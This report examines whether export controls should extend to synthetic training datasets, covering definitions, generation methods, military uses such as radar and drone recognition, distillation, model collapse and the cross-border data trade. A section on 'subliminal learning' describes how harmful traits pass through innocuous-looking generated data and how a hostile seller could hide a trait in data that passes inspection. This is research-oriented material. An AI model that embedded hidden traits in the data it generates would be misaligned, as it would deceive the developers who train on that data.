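# Export controls and non-proliferation rules for synthetic datasets

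## What is a synthetic dataset, and what is an export control?

A synthetic dataset is a collection of data generated by a simulation, an algorithm or an AI model rather than recorded from the world. Developers use synthetic datasets to train AI systems when real data is scarce, expensive or secret. An export control is a law that requires a seller to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. In December 2024 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous institute within the UN, asked whether export controls should extend to synthetic datasets.

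*Governance Implications of Synthetic Data in the Context of International Security*, a short seminar report by Mantellassi, discusses export controls on synthetic datasets in a single box. Mantellassi wrote that a market in synthetic datasets could develop, and that malicious actors could use what they bought there to build "disruptive AI capabilities". He left three questions for further research: whether states should in some cases control, monitor or restrict the trade; how the trade could affect arms control and non-proliferation (efforts to stop weapons from spreading); and whether export control lists should include some synthetic datasets or types of synthetic data. The box discusses only what could happen, and gives no example of a sale, a buyer or a dataset that had caused concern.

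UNIDIR held its *Technology and Security Seminar on Synthetic Data* (2024) online on 29 October 2024, as a half-day side event of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. The European Union supported the seminar, and UNIDIR invited diplomats, companies, civil society and academics. The six listed speakers included an AI engineer from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, the founder of a synthetic data company and a professor of law. None of them had a job title in export licensing. The report gives its author's views, not the UN's, so the question came without any mandate from states to act on it.

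### What counts as synthetic

Mantellassi used the United Nations University's definition of synthetic data as information from computer simulations or algorithms that reproduces some of the structure and statistics of real-world data. A synthetic dataset need not be based on a real one, although that wording suggests it always is. An earlier UNIDIR primer, *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), gave the example of dice with different weights. Someone who knows the physics can generate data on how they would fall without throwing any.

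Specialists disagree about whether data of that kind counts as synthetic. The term comes from official statistics, where Donald Rubin proposed in 1993 that agencies publish artificial records in place of confidential ones. Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), three statisticians at Statistics Netherlands, stay close to that origin in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*. They call data synthetic only if it comes from a model fitted to individual real records, so Deng's dice would be "simulated" rather than synthetic data. *The effects of using created synthetic images in computer vision training* (2025) defines the term in almost the opposite way. It applies "synthetic" to images that rendering software produces from a modelled scene, and excludes those from a generative adversarial network, a type of AI model in which one network makes images and another tries to tell them from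 real ones. The World Economic Forum's *Synthetic Data* (2025) accepts both kinds.

International standards have not settled the definition of synthetic data. ISO/IEC's *Overview of synthetic data in the context of AI systems* (2026) was still a committee draft in February 2026. For researchers, the differing definitions are mostly an inconvenience, but a control list attaches legal duties to its definitions. A legislator who copied either of the narrow definitions would leave out a large class of datasets that can train the same AI system. UNIDIR's question makes most sense with the broad definition, which covers both simulated and AI-generated data.

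Mantellassi also divided synthetic datasets into three forms. A fully synthetic dataset contains no real records. In a partially synthetic dataset, the maker replaces some sensitive values in real records with artificial ones. *Synthetic data*, guidance from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, gives the example of hospital emergency records in which the location and time of admission are artificial and the cause of admission is real. A hybrid dataset combines real and synthetic records.

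In *Rethinking Synthetic Data definitions*, Vallevik, Marshall and colleagues (2025) traced these categories through the literature. They found that "fully" and "partially" describe what a dataset contains, whereas "hybrid" originally named one technique for combining records, so a dataset can be both partial and hybrid. They prefer to sort synthetic data by whether it came from expert knowledge or simulation, from distorting real records one for one, or from a model that learned the general patterns of real data. Their concern is privacy, and they point out that even the last kind can leak, because a generative model sometimes reproduces a real record almost exactly. For the same reason, a dataset derived from secret data may still reveal some of it, even if the dataset is labelled "fully synthetic".

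### Three ways of making one

Simulation is the oldest way to make synthetic images. Programmers build a scene from three-dimensional models, and software calculates what a camera or other sensor would record. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) describes CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that runs on a commercial game engine and contains vehicles, buildings and road layouts at realistic scale. Researchers have used its images to enlarge small collections of street photographs.

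*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (Liiv, Soodla and colleagues, 2026) describes a military example of simulation. The team wanted to train a detector to find small drones in images from a heat-sensing camera on the ground. In Blender, a free 3D program, a script picked a background, placed up to three quadcopters in front of it at random positions and angles, varied the fog, light and lens settings, and made the drones glow so that they looked warm. The team then added blur and electronic noise to some of the images. This produced 20,000 images containing 29,945 drones. Nobody had to label them by hand because the script had set each drone's position, and this automatic labelling is a large part of simulation's appeal.

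The backgrounds were made with AI models rather than Blender. Liiv and colleagues had one model describe 1,751 photographs from the web, then fed the descriptions to FLUX, a model that turns text into pictures, and kept 1,362 of the thermal-style landscapes it produced. One dataset can thus mix methods, which complicates any attempt to regulate datasets by how they were made.

FLUX is a diffusion model, so it belongs to the second family, generative models fitted to real data. As Deng explains, developers corrupt images with random noise and train the model to remove it; the model can then produce new images from noise. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the Dutch research organisation TNO used FLUX to make training pictures of 15 military vehicles, including the Leopard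 and T90 tanks. Without further training, FLUX can draw a generic armoured vehicle but captures little of what distinguishes one type from another. The team therefore collected photographs from the web and trained a small add-on to the model for each vehicle, using either 8 or 24 photographs. A language model, GPT-4, wrote descriptions of new scenes. FLUX then produced 150 images of each vehicle, and another program drew a box around the vehicle in every image. With 8 photographs per vehicle, the team turned 120 real photographs into 2,250 labelled synthetic images.

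A language model can generate text and computer code directly. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) had a small open model rewrite ordinary web pages as tutorials, lists of questions and answers, tables and mathematics problems. The resulting dataset, FinePhrase, contains 486 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the team released it publicly with the prompts and code. For most kinds of rewriting, they found no benefit in using a model with more than about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

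*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a technical report on a language model from the chipmaker Nvidia, describes a synthetic dataset of programming problems and solutions. The developers took 91 programming concepts from a standard coding test and combined up to four at a time to generate about 14 million Python problems. They then had GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, write solutions of no more than 60 lines. This produced roughly 23 million pairs of problem and solution, of which about 15 million remained after cleaning. Unlike the TNO team with its tanks, the developers did not have to fit a new model to real examples first, because GPT-OSS-120B already contained the necessary knowledge.

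### How an export control works

Export controls start from lists of items. Governments usually keep one list for military items and another for dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. The European Commission's *List of dual-use items* (2025) is the dual-use list for the European Union. Each entry has a code and a technical description, often with a numerical threshold. The code 6A003, for instance, covers certain cameras. The 6 is the category for sensors and lasers, and the A means equipment. The entry exempts many heat-sensing cameras that record nine frames a second or fewer, and manufacturers sell models that stay just under that limit. Other letters stand for test and production equipment, materials, software and technology, but none stands for data. "Technology" here means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

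Exporters must check whether their products are on a control list. The UK government's *The UK military list of items that require export authorisation* (2013), a web page it still updates, tells companies that the lists change about twice a year and that they are responsible for using the latest version. A company whose product is listed applies to its national authority for a licence, stating what it wants to send, to whom and for what purpose. Officials consider the buyer and the likely use, and may approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Listed products can therefore still be exported to some buyers, so a European maker of high-end thermal cameras may get a licence to sell them to a foreign fire service but be refused one to sell the same model to an army under embargo.

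Control lists are always updated after new products appear, so most systems add a catch-all control, which can require a licence for an unlisted item. Under the EU's dual-use regulation, an exporter needs a licence if, for example, the authorities inform them that the goods may be intended for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or for a military use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who already knows of such a use has to notify the authorities. Because the catch-all depends on knowledge about the customer, and not on the properties of the item as a list entry does, it needs no new drafting to cover a new kind of product such as a dataset.

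These rules can apply even when nothing physical crosses a border. According to the law firm Entropy, the EU regulation covers goods, software and technology, and governs technical assistance and brokering as well as exports. Emailing a controlled blueprint to a customer abroad is an export, and so is putting it on a server for that customer to download. Specialists call this an intangible transfer. Datasets are usually sent this way, without passing through customs inspection.

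The public-domain exemption, however, generally frees information and software from the controls if anyone can obtain them and pass them on without restriction, even where the same material would need a licence if a company kept it private. Copyright alone does not count as a restriction. The exemption protects publishing and teaching, and it also reflects a practical limit, since a licence requirement cannot keep a foreign buyer from getting something that is free on the web. FinePhrase is an open dataset of this sort. A company that sold a similar collection to selected customers under a confidentiality agreement could not rely on the exemption.

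Most of the entries on national lists come from four groups of states, the multilateral export control regimes:

- The Wassenaar Arrangement, which dates from 1996 and has 42 participating states, deals with conventional arms and dual-use goods and technologies.
- The Missile Technology Control Regime seeks to limit the spread of missiles, rockets, uncrewed aircraft and the technology behind them.
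- The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets guidelines for nuclear exports and for exports of other items with nuclear uses.
- The Australia Group covers materials and equipment that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

Members of the regimes agree on control lists, and each government then writes the changes into its own law, as the UK did with *The Export Control Amendment Regulations 2025* (2025). The regimes are not treaties and cannot license or punish anybody themselves. Wassenaar decides by consensus, so one member can block a new entry, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-proliferation organisation NTI. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a 2025 review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that a Russian veto kept several proposed items off the Wassenaar lists, and that a growing number of states, along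 with the EU, adopted controls on such items anyway. Controls on synthetic datasets could therefore come through either agreement among all 42 Wassenaar states or separate national measures.

### Dataset, generator, weights and access

Discussions of "controlling synthetic data" can easily confuse four different things. The tank project at TNO involved all four.

The dataset is the 2,250 labelled pictures. These files do nothing by themselves, but a buyer can copy them at no cost and use them to train any number of systems.

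The generator is whatever produced the files, in this case FLUX with its 15 add-ons. Anyone who has the generator can make as many new pictures as they like, of scenes that the original dataset never included. For the drone pictures of Liiv and colleagues, the generator was Blender, some scripts, 3D models of quadcopters and FLUX. Much of that is general-purpose software with a huge number of civilian users, and a control on it would affect film studios and game designers long before it hindered a weapons programme.

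The trained model is the detector that learned from the pictures. Its abilities are stored in its weights, the numerical values that training produced. A buyer who wants to recognise tanks and can get those weights does not need the dataset, but a buyer of the dataset still needs computing power, a suitable model to start from and usually some real images. FLUX also has weights, so a generator may itself be a trained model, and one file can fall under both headings depending on how its owner uses it.

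Access means being able to send requests to a model that stays on someone else's computers. The TNO team sent instructions to GPT-4 and got scene descriptions back, while OpenAI kept the weights. GPT-4 contributed only the descriptions to their project, but a customer who wanted text or code could obtain a whole training set this way. Doing this to train another model to imitate the stronger one is called distillation. Nvidia did not need this kind of access for its Python problems, because anyone can download GPT-OSS-120B and run it.

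These differences affect what a control could achieve. Refusing a licence for the tank pictures would have stopped one set of files, but the photographs behind them would still have been on the web and FLUX would still have been available to adapt. Access is difficult to control for a different reason. An exporter normally knows what it is selling and can check it against a list before shipment. A company that offers a language model over the internet does not know in advance what customers will ask, and the dataset is created only as a customer, possibly in another country, collects the answers.

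## How much capability does a synthetic dataset give its buyer?

Restricting the sale of a dataset makes sense only if the buyer would otherwise lack something important. Researchers can measure what synthetic data adds fairly directly by training one model on synthetic data, another on real data and a third on both, then testing all three on real examples that none of them has seen. Published experiments of this kind suggest that synthetic data is far more useful for language models than for most military sensing.

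Armed forces still have good reasons to want synthetic data. Foreign weapons are hard to photograph, and recordings are of little use for training until somebody has labelled them. Deng cites a survey in which only 13% of active-duty US personnel thought their defence agency had the systems to label data effectively. Simulated data does not need to be labelled by hand.

### Radar images of military vehicles

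Researchers have studied this question longest with synthetic aperture radar, where "synthetic" describes the antenna, not the data. An aircraft or satellite sends out radar pulses as it moves, and software combines the echoes into a picture. This works at night and through cloud, and metal vehicles stand out clearly, but even a small change in viewing angle alters their appearance. A recognition system therefore needs thousands of labelled images, and each real one requires a flight. The main public collection of real images, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s.

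In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE, a dataset of about 1,300 pairs of images covering ten types of vehicle, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024). Each pair contains a real radar image and a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same angle. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes how the dataset's makers adjusted the doors, hatches and equipment on their computer models to match photographs from the original flights. They checked details down to about three centimetres, the wavelength of the radar. They wanted to remove every avoidable difference between the real and simulated images so that researchers could study the differences that remained.

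A neural network trained on real radar images from the SAMPLE dataset recognised other real images almost perfectly, while the same kind of network trained only on the simulated images did much worse. The US Air Force Research Laboratory published part of SAMPLE and restricted the full dataset to US government agencies and their contractors. The full dataset also contains real images, so this restriction is only weak evidence that the simulated ones are sensitive.

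Two years later Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) trained only on SAMPLE's simulated images, combined several techniques for making models less sensitive to such differences, and reached almost 95% accuracy on the real ones. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, objected that SAMPLE was too easy. Its makers knew exactly how each vehicle stood when the real images were taken. They had also shifted the real images to line up with the simulated ones, which requires already knowing which vehicle is in the picture. In a slightly less favourable test, accuracy fell to 66%. An army trying to recognise an enemy's vehicles would also face less favourable conditions, so the 95% result is a poor guide to what a buyer would get.

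More recent French work is harder to dismiss. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) used ordinary 3D models from the internet, one for each of ten MSTAR vehicles, without trying to match them to the vehicles in the test. They compared two simulators. MOCEM, which the company Scalian has developed for the French defence ministry for over twenty years, detects known types of strong reflection. Salsa, a newer program, traces rays as they bounce off the vehicle and the ground. Recognition systems trained on MOCEM's images identified 80.6% of the real MSTAR images correctly, those trained on Salsa's images 86.4%, and those trained on both 87.9%. Many of the remaining errors came from confusing two similar Soviet tanks, the T-62 and the T-72. The team reported similar results on a second set of real images, showing different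 vehicles and taken with a different radar, which the people training the systems had never seen.

So a buyer with no real radar images could get a fairly good recogniser for ten vehicles, at least on a test where the vehicles stood in the open. But a buyer with access to Salsa might not need to buy the dataset, because they could generate a replacement in minutes. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salsa produced 21,600 images (ten vehicles, each seen from three heights and 720 directions) in about seven minutes on a single RTX 4090, an Nvidia gaming graphics card. Training a recogniser then took a few hours.

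Somebody without Salsa would have to know which details of the physics matter. When the simulation left out reflections between vehicle and ground, accuracy was 77.9%. Including reflections from perfectly flat ground raised it only to 79.4%, but with rough ground most results were between 85% and 86%. The training method matters too. Camus and colleagues mention another French team that got almost 71% from MOCEM images, about ten points less than Camus's team got with the same simulator. The two teams may have generated different images, so skill may not explain the whole difference, but a buyer with the files and a standard training program should expect less than the published score.

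Simulated images become much more useful when the buyer also has a few real ones. *Improving SAR ATR using synthetic data via transfer learning* (Raeker, Hill and colleagues, 2023) reports tests on five vehicle types. Training on SAMPLE's simulated images alone gave 64.4% accuracy, and training on about 45 real images alone gave 77.2%. Training first on the simulated images and then on the real ones gave 90.6%. The benefit was much smaller in another experiment, where the simulated images showed five vehicles and the real ones showed five others. The network had learned something general about radar images, but most of the benefit came from simulated images of the same vehicles it had to recognise. A dataset's military usefulness therefore depends much more on what it depicts than on its size or format.

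### Drones, tanks and oil platforms

Training on simulated data alone has worked less well for cameras than for radar. Liiv and colleagues compared training on their 20,000 synthetic thermal images of drones with training on 100 real ones, using three families of detection model and a test set of 3,000 real images. In two of the three families, every model did better after training on the real images. The exception was Faster R-CNN, an older design, which had learned almost nothing from the 100 real images.

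Training on the synthetic pictures first and the 100 real ones afterwards improved all the models. The best of them scored between 0.71 and 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Liiv and colleagues also found that brightness varied more than four times as much within the outline of a real drone, which heats unevenly, as within that of a synthetic one. The simulation also did not imitate how thermal cameras adjust their contrast from scene to scene, which differs by manufacturer. A buyer would therefore want real images from its own camera, which the seller may not have.

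TNO's tank experiment allows a rough estimate of how many real photographs a synthetic dataset is equivalent to. Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector on different mixtures of data and tested it on 449 real photographs of the 15 vehicles. The training data included the FLUX pictures and 2,250 conventional simulated images rendered from 3D models. They also generated a version of the FLUX pictures using the outlines of those 3D models as a guide, because FLUX tended not to follow written instructions about viewpoint. The score, mean average precision, measures how well a detector finds the vehicle and names its type, on a scale from 0 to 100.

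| Training data | 8 real photographs per vehicle | 24 real photographs per vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| FLUX pictures only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real and FLUX | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and 3D simulation | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| Real, 3D simulation and FLUX | 79.1 | 88.4 |
| Real, 3D simulation and FLUX with outlines | 82.7 | 89.3 |

The 3D simulation alone scored only 26.6. Even the "FLUX only" results depended on the real photographs behind the add-ons.

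The detector scored 82.7 with 8 photographs per vehicle and all 4,500 synthetic pictures, and 83.1 with 24 photographs per vehicle and no synthetic pictures. The synthetic pictures therefore helped about as much as 16 more photographs of each vehicle, or 240 in total. The team had found its photographs on the web, so a buyer who could do the same would gain little from the synthetic dataset. Such a dataset would be more useful for a rarely photographed vehicle, particularly if the seller had an accurate 3D model of it.

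*Deep learning-based object detection of offshore platforms on Sentinel-1 Imagery* (2025) reports a more extreme, civilian example, in which researchers tried to find oil and gas platforms in satellite radar images. They tested their detectors on seas that were separate from the training seas and contained 3,960 platforms. A detector trained only on 15,000 synthetic examples found 13 of them, and the researchers suspected that the generator's artificial textures were the cause. Training on real data alone gave an F1 score of 0.85 (a measure that combines missed objects and false alarms, with 1 as the best possible), and adding synthetic examples raised it to 0.90. Most of that improvement came from clusters of connected platforms, of which the researchers had only 271 real examples for training. Compared with the French radar results, this suggests that "simulated radar data" can be anything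 from nearly sufficient to nearly worthless, depending on who made it.

AI-generated images are also weaker training data than suitable real images from the collection the generator learned from, so a buyer who can get the originals is better off with them. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) cites a comparison involving Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge public collection of web pictures. Classifiers trained on its output did consistently worse than classifiers trained on suitable real pictures from that collection.

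### Why a little real data helps so much

The synthetic-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a model trained on synthetic data is used on real data. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to close it. A model trained on simulated pictures learns whatever distinguishes one object from another in those pictures, including artifacts of the software. For example, if simulated tanks have slightly cleaner edges than their surroundings, a detector can learn to find tanks by their clean edges, and this will fail on photographs of real tanks.

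One remedy is to vary the simulation widely. Developers randomize the lighting, textures, backgrounds and positions, often without trying to make the images look natural, in the hope that real conditions will fall within the range. Several studies in the review found that more variety helped more than greater realism did. The other remedy is to add real images, which Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest correct the false shortcuts. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real and on synthetic images differ mainly in their later layers, where the network combines simple features such as edges into whole objects. A few real examples might be enough to adjust those combinations, whereas learning the simple features from scratch would take far more. The researchers still regard the size of the effect as an open question, and doubt that anyone can close the gap completely, because nobody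 can simulate conditions they have not thought of.

Synthetic and real data do not simply substitute for each other, which matters for export controls. A synthetic dataset helps most when the buyer has a little real data. A buyer with none often gets a poor system, and one with plenty gains a few points of performance.

### Language models trained on written reasoning

The gap between simulated and real data mostly disappears with language models. A simulated thermal image only resembles what a camera will record, but a correct solution to a mathematics problem is still correct if a model wrote it. The dataset also contains text, which is what the buyer wants the system to produce.

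The best-known demonstration came from the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Its model R1 wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. It learned to do this largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes how the company then collected about 800,000 examples, about 600,000 of them with reasoning, and used them to fine-tune six smaller open models from the Qwen and Llama families. Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen dataset. This was distillation in its simplest form, with no reinforcement learning for the smaller models.

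DeepSeek tested the fine-tuned models on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for secondary-school pupils. The fine-tuned Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 79.8% for R1, a model about twenty times as large. DeepSeek also applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, which reached 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps. Fine-tuning on the dataset improved the small model more than reinforcement learning did, and most buyers could not have carried out such expensive training themselves.

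A much smaller dataset can have a similar effect. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) selected 1,000 questions from a pool of 59,000 for difficulty, variety and quality, with reasoning written by a Google model. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. The model's score on the same competition rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the team forced it to reason for longer. The test has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and small differences mean little. Still, the selected questions gave a much higher score than 1,000 chosen at random from the same pool (36.7%), and almost as high a score as all 59,000 (53.3%).

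The Qwen model had already learned a great deal of mathematics from its original training, and the 1,000 examples probably taught it to use that knowledge, by working slowly and checking its steps, rather than teaching it much new mathematics. If so, someone who trained a weak model on the same examples would gain much less, and the result depended as much on the free availability of strong base models as on the dataset. The 800,000 examples may have taught more that was new, but DeepSeek's experiment cannot separate new learning from ability the base models already had.

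Larger public datasets improved on these results within months. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten, Keh and colleagues, 2025) describes more than a thousand experiments on how to build such a dataset. The resulting public dataset contains 1.2 million examples with reasoning generated by the open model QwQ-32B. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it solved 53% of the problems in the 2025 AIME, about 15 percentage points more than DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. Training on QwQ-32B's output also produced better models than training on R1's, although R1 itself scored higher on the tests. A seller therefore does not need the strongest model to produce a valuable dataset, and a control that covered only the output of the best models would miss some of the most useful data.

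### Does generated data wear out?

Some people expect synthetic data to lose value as more of it circulates. Mantellassi mentions this risk, called model collapse, in which a model trained repeatedly on the output of its earlier versions gradually loses information about the original data.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) showed that a small language model from Meta degraded when each new version was trained on the previous version's output. The researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next version on that dataset, and repeated the process. Rare material disappeared first, because each version produced unusual text less often than it appeared in the training data. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval architecture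 had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The damage was much smaller when the researchers kept 10% of the original data in every round.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer, Dey and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that the experiment assumed something developers rarely do, which is to throw away the old data each time. They worked out both cases for linear regression, the simplest kind of statistical model. Let E be the average test error that comes from the noise in the first, real dataset. If each generation trains only on the previous generation's output, every round adds the same amount of new error, so after n rounds the total is

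n × E,

and this grows without limit. If each round's data is added to everything that came before, the new batch makes up only one part in i of the data at round i. Its noise shifts the model by a factor of 1/i, which contributes 1/i² to the squared error. The total is then

E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

and this never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. The team found the same pattern in experiments with small language models and image generators: error climbed when new data replaced the old, and stayed roughly stable when it accumulated.

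The second case is closer to what a buyer would do. A buyer usually trains on a dataset once or a few times, alongside other material, so model collapse hardly affects them. Collapse would matter more to a group that owned a generator, had no real data and hoped to improve the generator by training it on its own output for years. Even this group could slow the decline by discarding wrong answers wherever a computer can check them, as in much of mathematics and programming.

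### Traits that nobody can see in the data

An export official can't always tell what a dataset can do by reading some of it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le, Chua and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the correct format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of these examples. When asked for its favourite animal, the fine-tuned copy chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

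The same thing happened with a harmful trait. The team fine-tuned a larger model to write insecure code, which also makes models give hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions. This model also produced lists of numbers, and the researchers removed any lists containing numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. A model trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while models trained on lists from a normal teacher almost never did.

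The effect generally appeared only when the teacher and the student had started from the same base model. Numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano, for example, did not produce it in a Qwen model. This is because training leaves small traces of a model's weights throughout its output, and these affect only a network with nearly the same weights. Cloud and colleagues proved a limited version of this mathematically. If the two models share a starting point, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs cannot move the student further from the teacher, and normally moves it closer.

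Most of these experiments transmitted preferences and dispositions, which a weapons programme would not pay for. But in one toy example the researchers transmitted a skill. They trained a small network on a teacher's outputs for images of pure noise. Those outputs had no evident connection to digits, yet the network learned to read handwritten digits with more than 50% accuracy. Nobody has shown that this would work for a valuable military ability in a large model. If it did, officials could not tell whether a dataset needed a licence from a description of its visible contents alone. They would also have to ask which model had produced it and which model the customer planned to train. The buyer also runs a risk, because a hostile seller could hide a trait in data that passes inspection. The buyer could remove most of that risk by training a different base model from the one behind the data.

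### What the buyer still needs

The French radar recogniser is a convenient example because the team described every stage. Suppose a foreign buyer wants to recognise the ten MSTAR vehicles and obtains either the 21,600 images, the Salsa simulator or the weights of the finished recogniser.

| The buyer still needs | With the dataset | With the generator | With the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | One good graphics card for some hours | The same, plus minutes to make the images | Enough to run the recogniser |
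| A base model | A published network design | A published network design | Nothing |
| Real data | Some radar images to check the result | 3D models, details of the radar, and some images to check the result | Some radar images to check the result |
| Skill | A training method suited to simulated data | The same, plus knowledge of radar simulation | Little, unless the radar or the vehicles change |
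| To add an eleventh vehicle | New images from the seller | A 3D model of it | New images and further training |

A buyer gets the quickest capability from the weights and the most lasting from the generator. The dataset falls in between and is the easiest of the three to replace. It saves the buyer from acquiring a simulator, but it covers only ten vehicles as they would appear on one kind of radar, so if the enemy fields a new tank, the buyer has to return to the seller for more data.

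For language models the order is different. The generator, such as R1, is usually a stronger model than the buyer could make from its output. Someone who has R1's weights needs the dataset only to produce a smaller version that is cheaper to run. Someone who has only the dataset needs a base model, which is free to download, between half an hour and several days on rented chips, and the ability to fine-tune a model, which many thousands of programmers have. They need no real data beyond what went into the base model. DeepSeek did not publish its 800,000 examples, but it published the weights of R1 and all six smaller models, so anyone could download the capability without the dataset.

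## Who sells training data across borders, and what US law could stop the sales?

American data companies sell training material to Chinese AI developers, and the head of one seller, Mercor, has confirmed it. People write much of this material, so the trade only partly overlaps with the synthetic datasets that UNIDIR asked about. It is still useful evidence of who buys training data abroad and how far US law can reach the sellers.

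### What the companies sell

For years, data companies mostly labelled pictures and text. Contrary Research, which analyses private companies for investors, describes their move to the later stages of training, when a developer turns a general language model into one that can do particular jobs. Workers for Surge AI, a large American seller, compare a model's answers and record which they prefer, according to AI Engineer's company profile *Surge AI*. They also write demonstrations of how to use a computer or reason through a problem. Surge also sells scoring guides, programs that mark a model's work, and practice environments for reinforcement learning.

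A practice environment is simulated software in which a model attempts tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of an imitation of the Bloomberg terminal, which financial firms use to look up market data. The model must find five-year growth rates for a list of companies, and a grading program compares its figures with the correct ones. An imitation of Excel can support hundreds of tasks.

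Such an environment is more like a generator than a dataset, because every attempt produces a new record. A developer can train a second model on the successful attempts, much as DeepSeek did with R1's solutions. If only datasets required a licence, a buyer could still import the environment and make the dataset at home.

| Product | What the buyer receives | Human-made or synthetic? |
|---|---|---|
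| Labels and preferences | Human judgements about pictures, text or a model's answers | Human judgements, sometimes about synthetic text |
| Expert solutions | Worked problems and demonstrations of professional tasks | Human-made, if the seller is honest |
| Workplace records | Code, messages and files from real companies | Recorded from the world |
| Practice environments | Simulated software, tasks and a grader | Artificial software, with tasks that people often write |
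| Model-written reasoning | Questions with AI-generated solutions | Synthetic |
| Simulated images | Pictures with automatic labels | Synthetic |

The market for real records is also growing. Sina's *AI训练转向聊天记录、电子邮件等真实工作数据，报价高达数十万美元* (2026) reported that Mercor has been looking for start-ups that have failed or found a buyer, and offering up to several hundred thousand dollars for their code, emails, Slack messages and Zoom recordings.

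It can be hard to tell whether a person or a machine wrote a dataset. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, some sellers reportedly pay experts to put their names to synthetic data because human data sells for high prices. A single record of what a real user did can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $150 to $440), and a full record of a complex work task about 10,000 yuan. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) describes suppliers who label the first 5% of an order carefully and pad out the rest. Buyers have learned to train a model with and without each supplier's data and drop the suppliers whose data makes no difference. That test would not help a licensing officer decide whether a shipment was synthetic, because a synthetic dataset may work as well as a human-made one.

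The recent reporting on sales to China concerns data for language models. There is much less evidence about sales of simulated images, which have the clearest military uses.

### How large is the trade?

The most quoted figure is from Forbes, which reported that China's six largest AI labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. *Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) lists Surge AI, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing as reported sellers. *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that the $500 million covers a broad category of services, with no separate estimate for practice environments. There is no separate estimate for synthetic data either.

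An even split of $500 million among six labs would be about $83 million each. That is modest by American standards. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) put spending by each of the leading labs at roughly $1 billion a year.

Even so, the Forbes figure looks high. Mercor's chief executive said that Chinese customers provide less than 1% of its revenue, according to RB.RU's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* (2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports, from a financial document, that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, so at that rate it earned at most about $6 million from China in those six months. *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety* (2026), a commentary from the state-run Global Times on People's Daily Online, gives a figure of about 2% of second-quarter revenue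 for one unnamed seller. Surge AI, which had revenue of about $1.2 billion in 2024, is big enough to account for much of the rest of the Forbes figure, but none of these reports gives its Chinese sales.

Huxiu also estimated China's total core budget for advanced training data at 1 to 2 billion yuan, or at most $300 million. Even if all of that went to American companies, it would be well below $500 million. The two estimates may count different products. Until someone publishes sales by company, it is safer to assume that the trade is worth tens to hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

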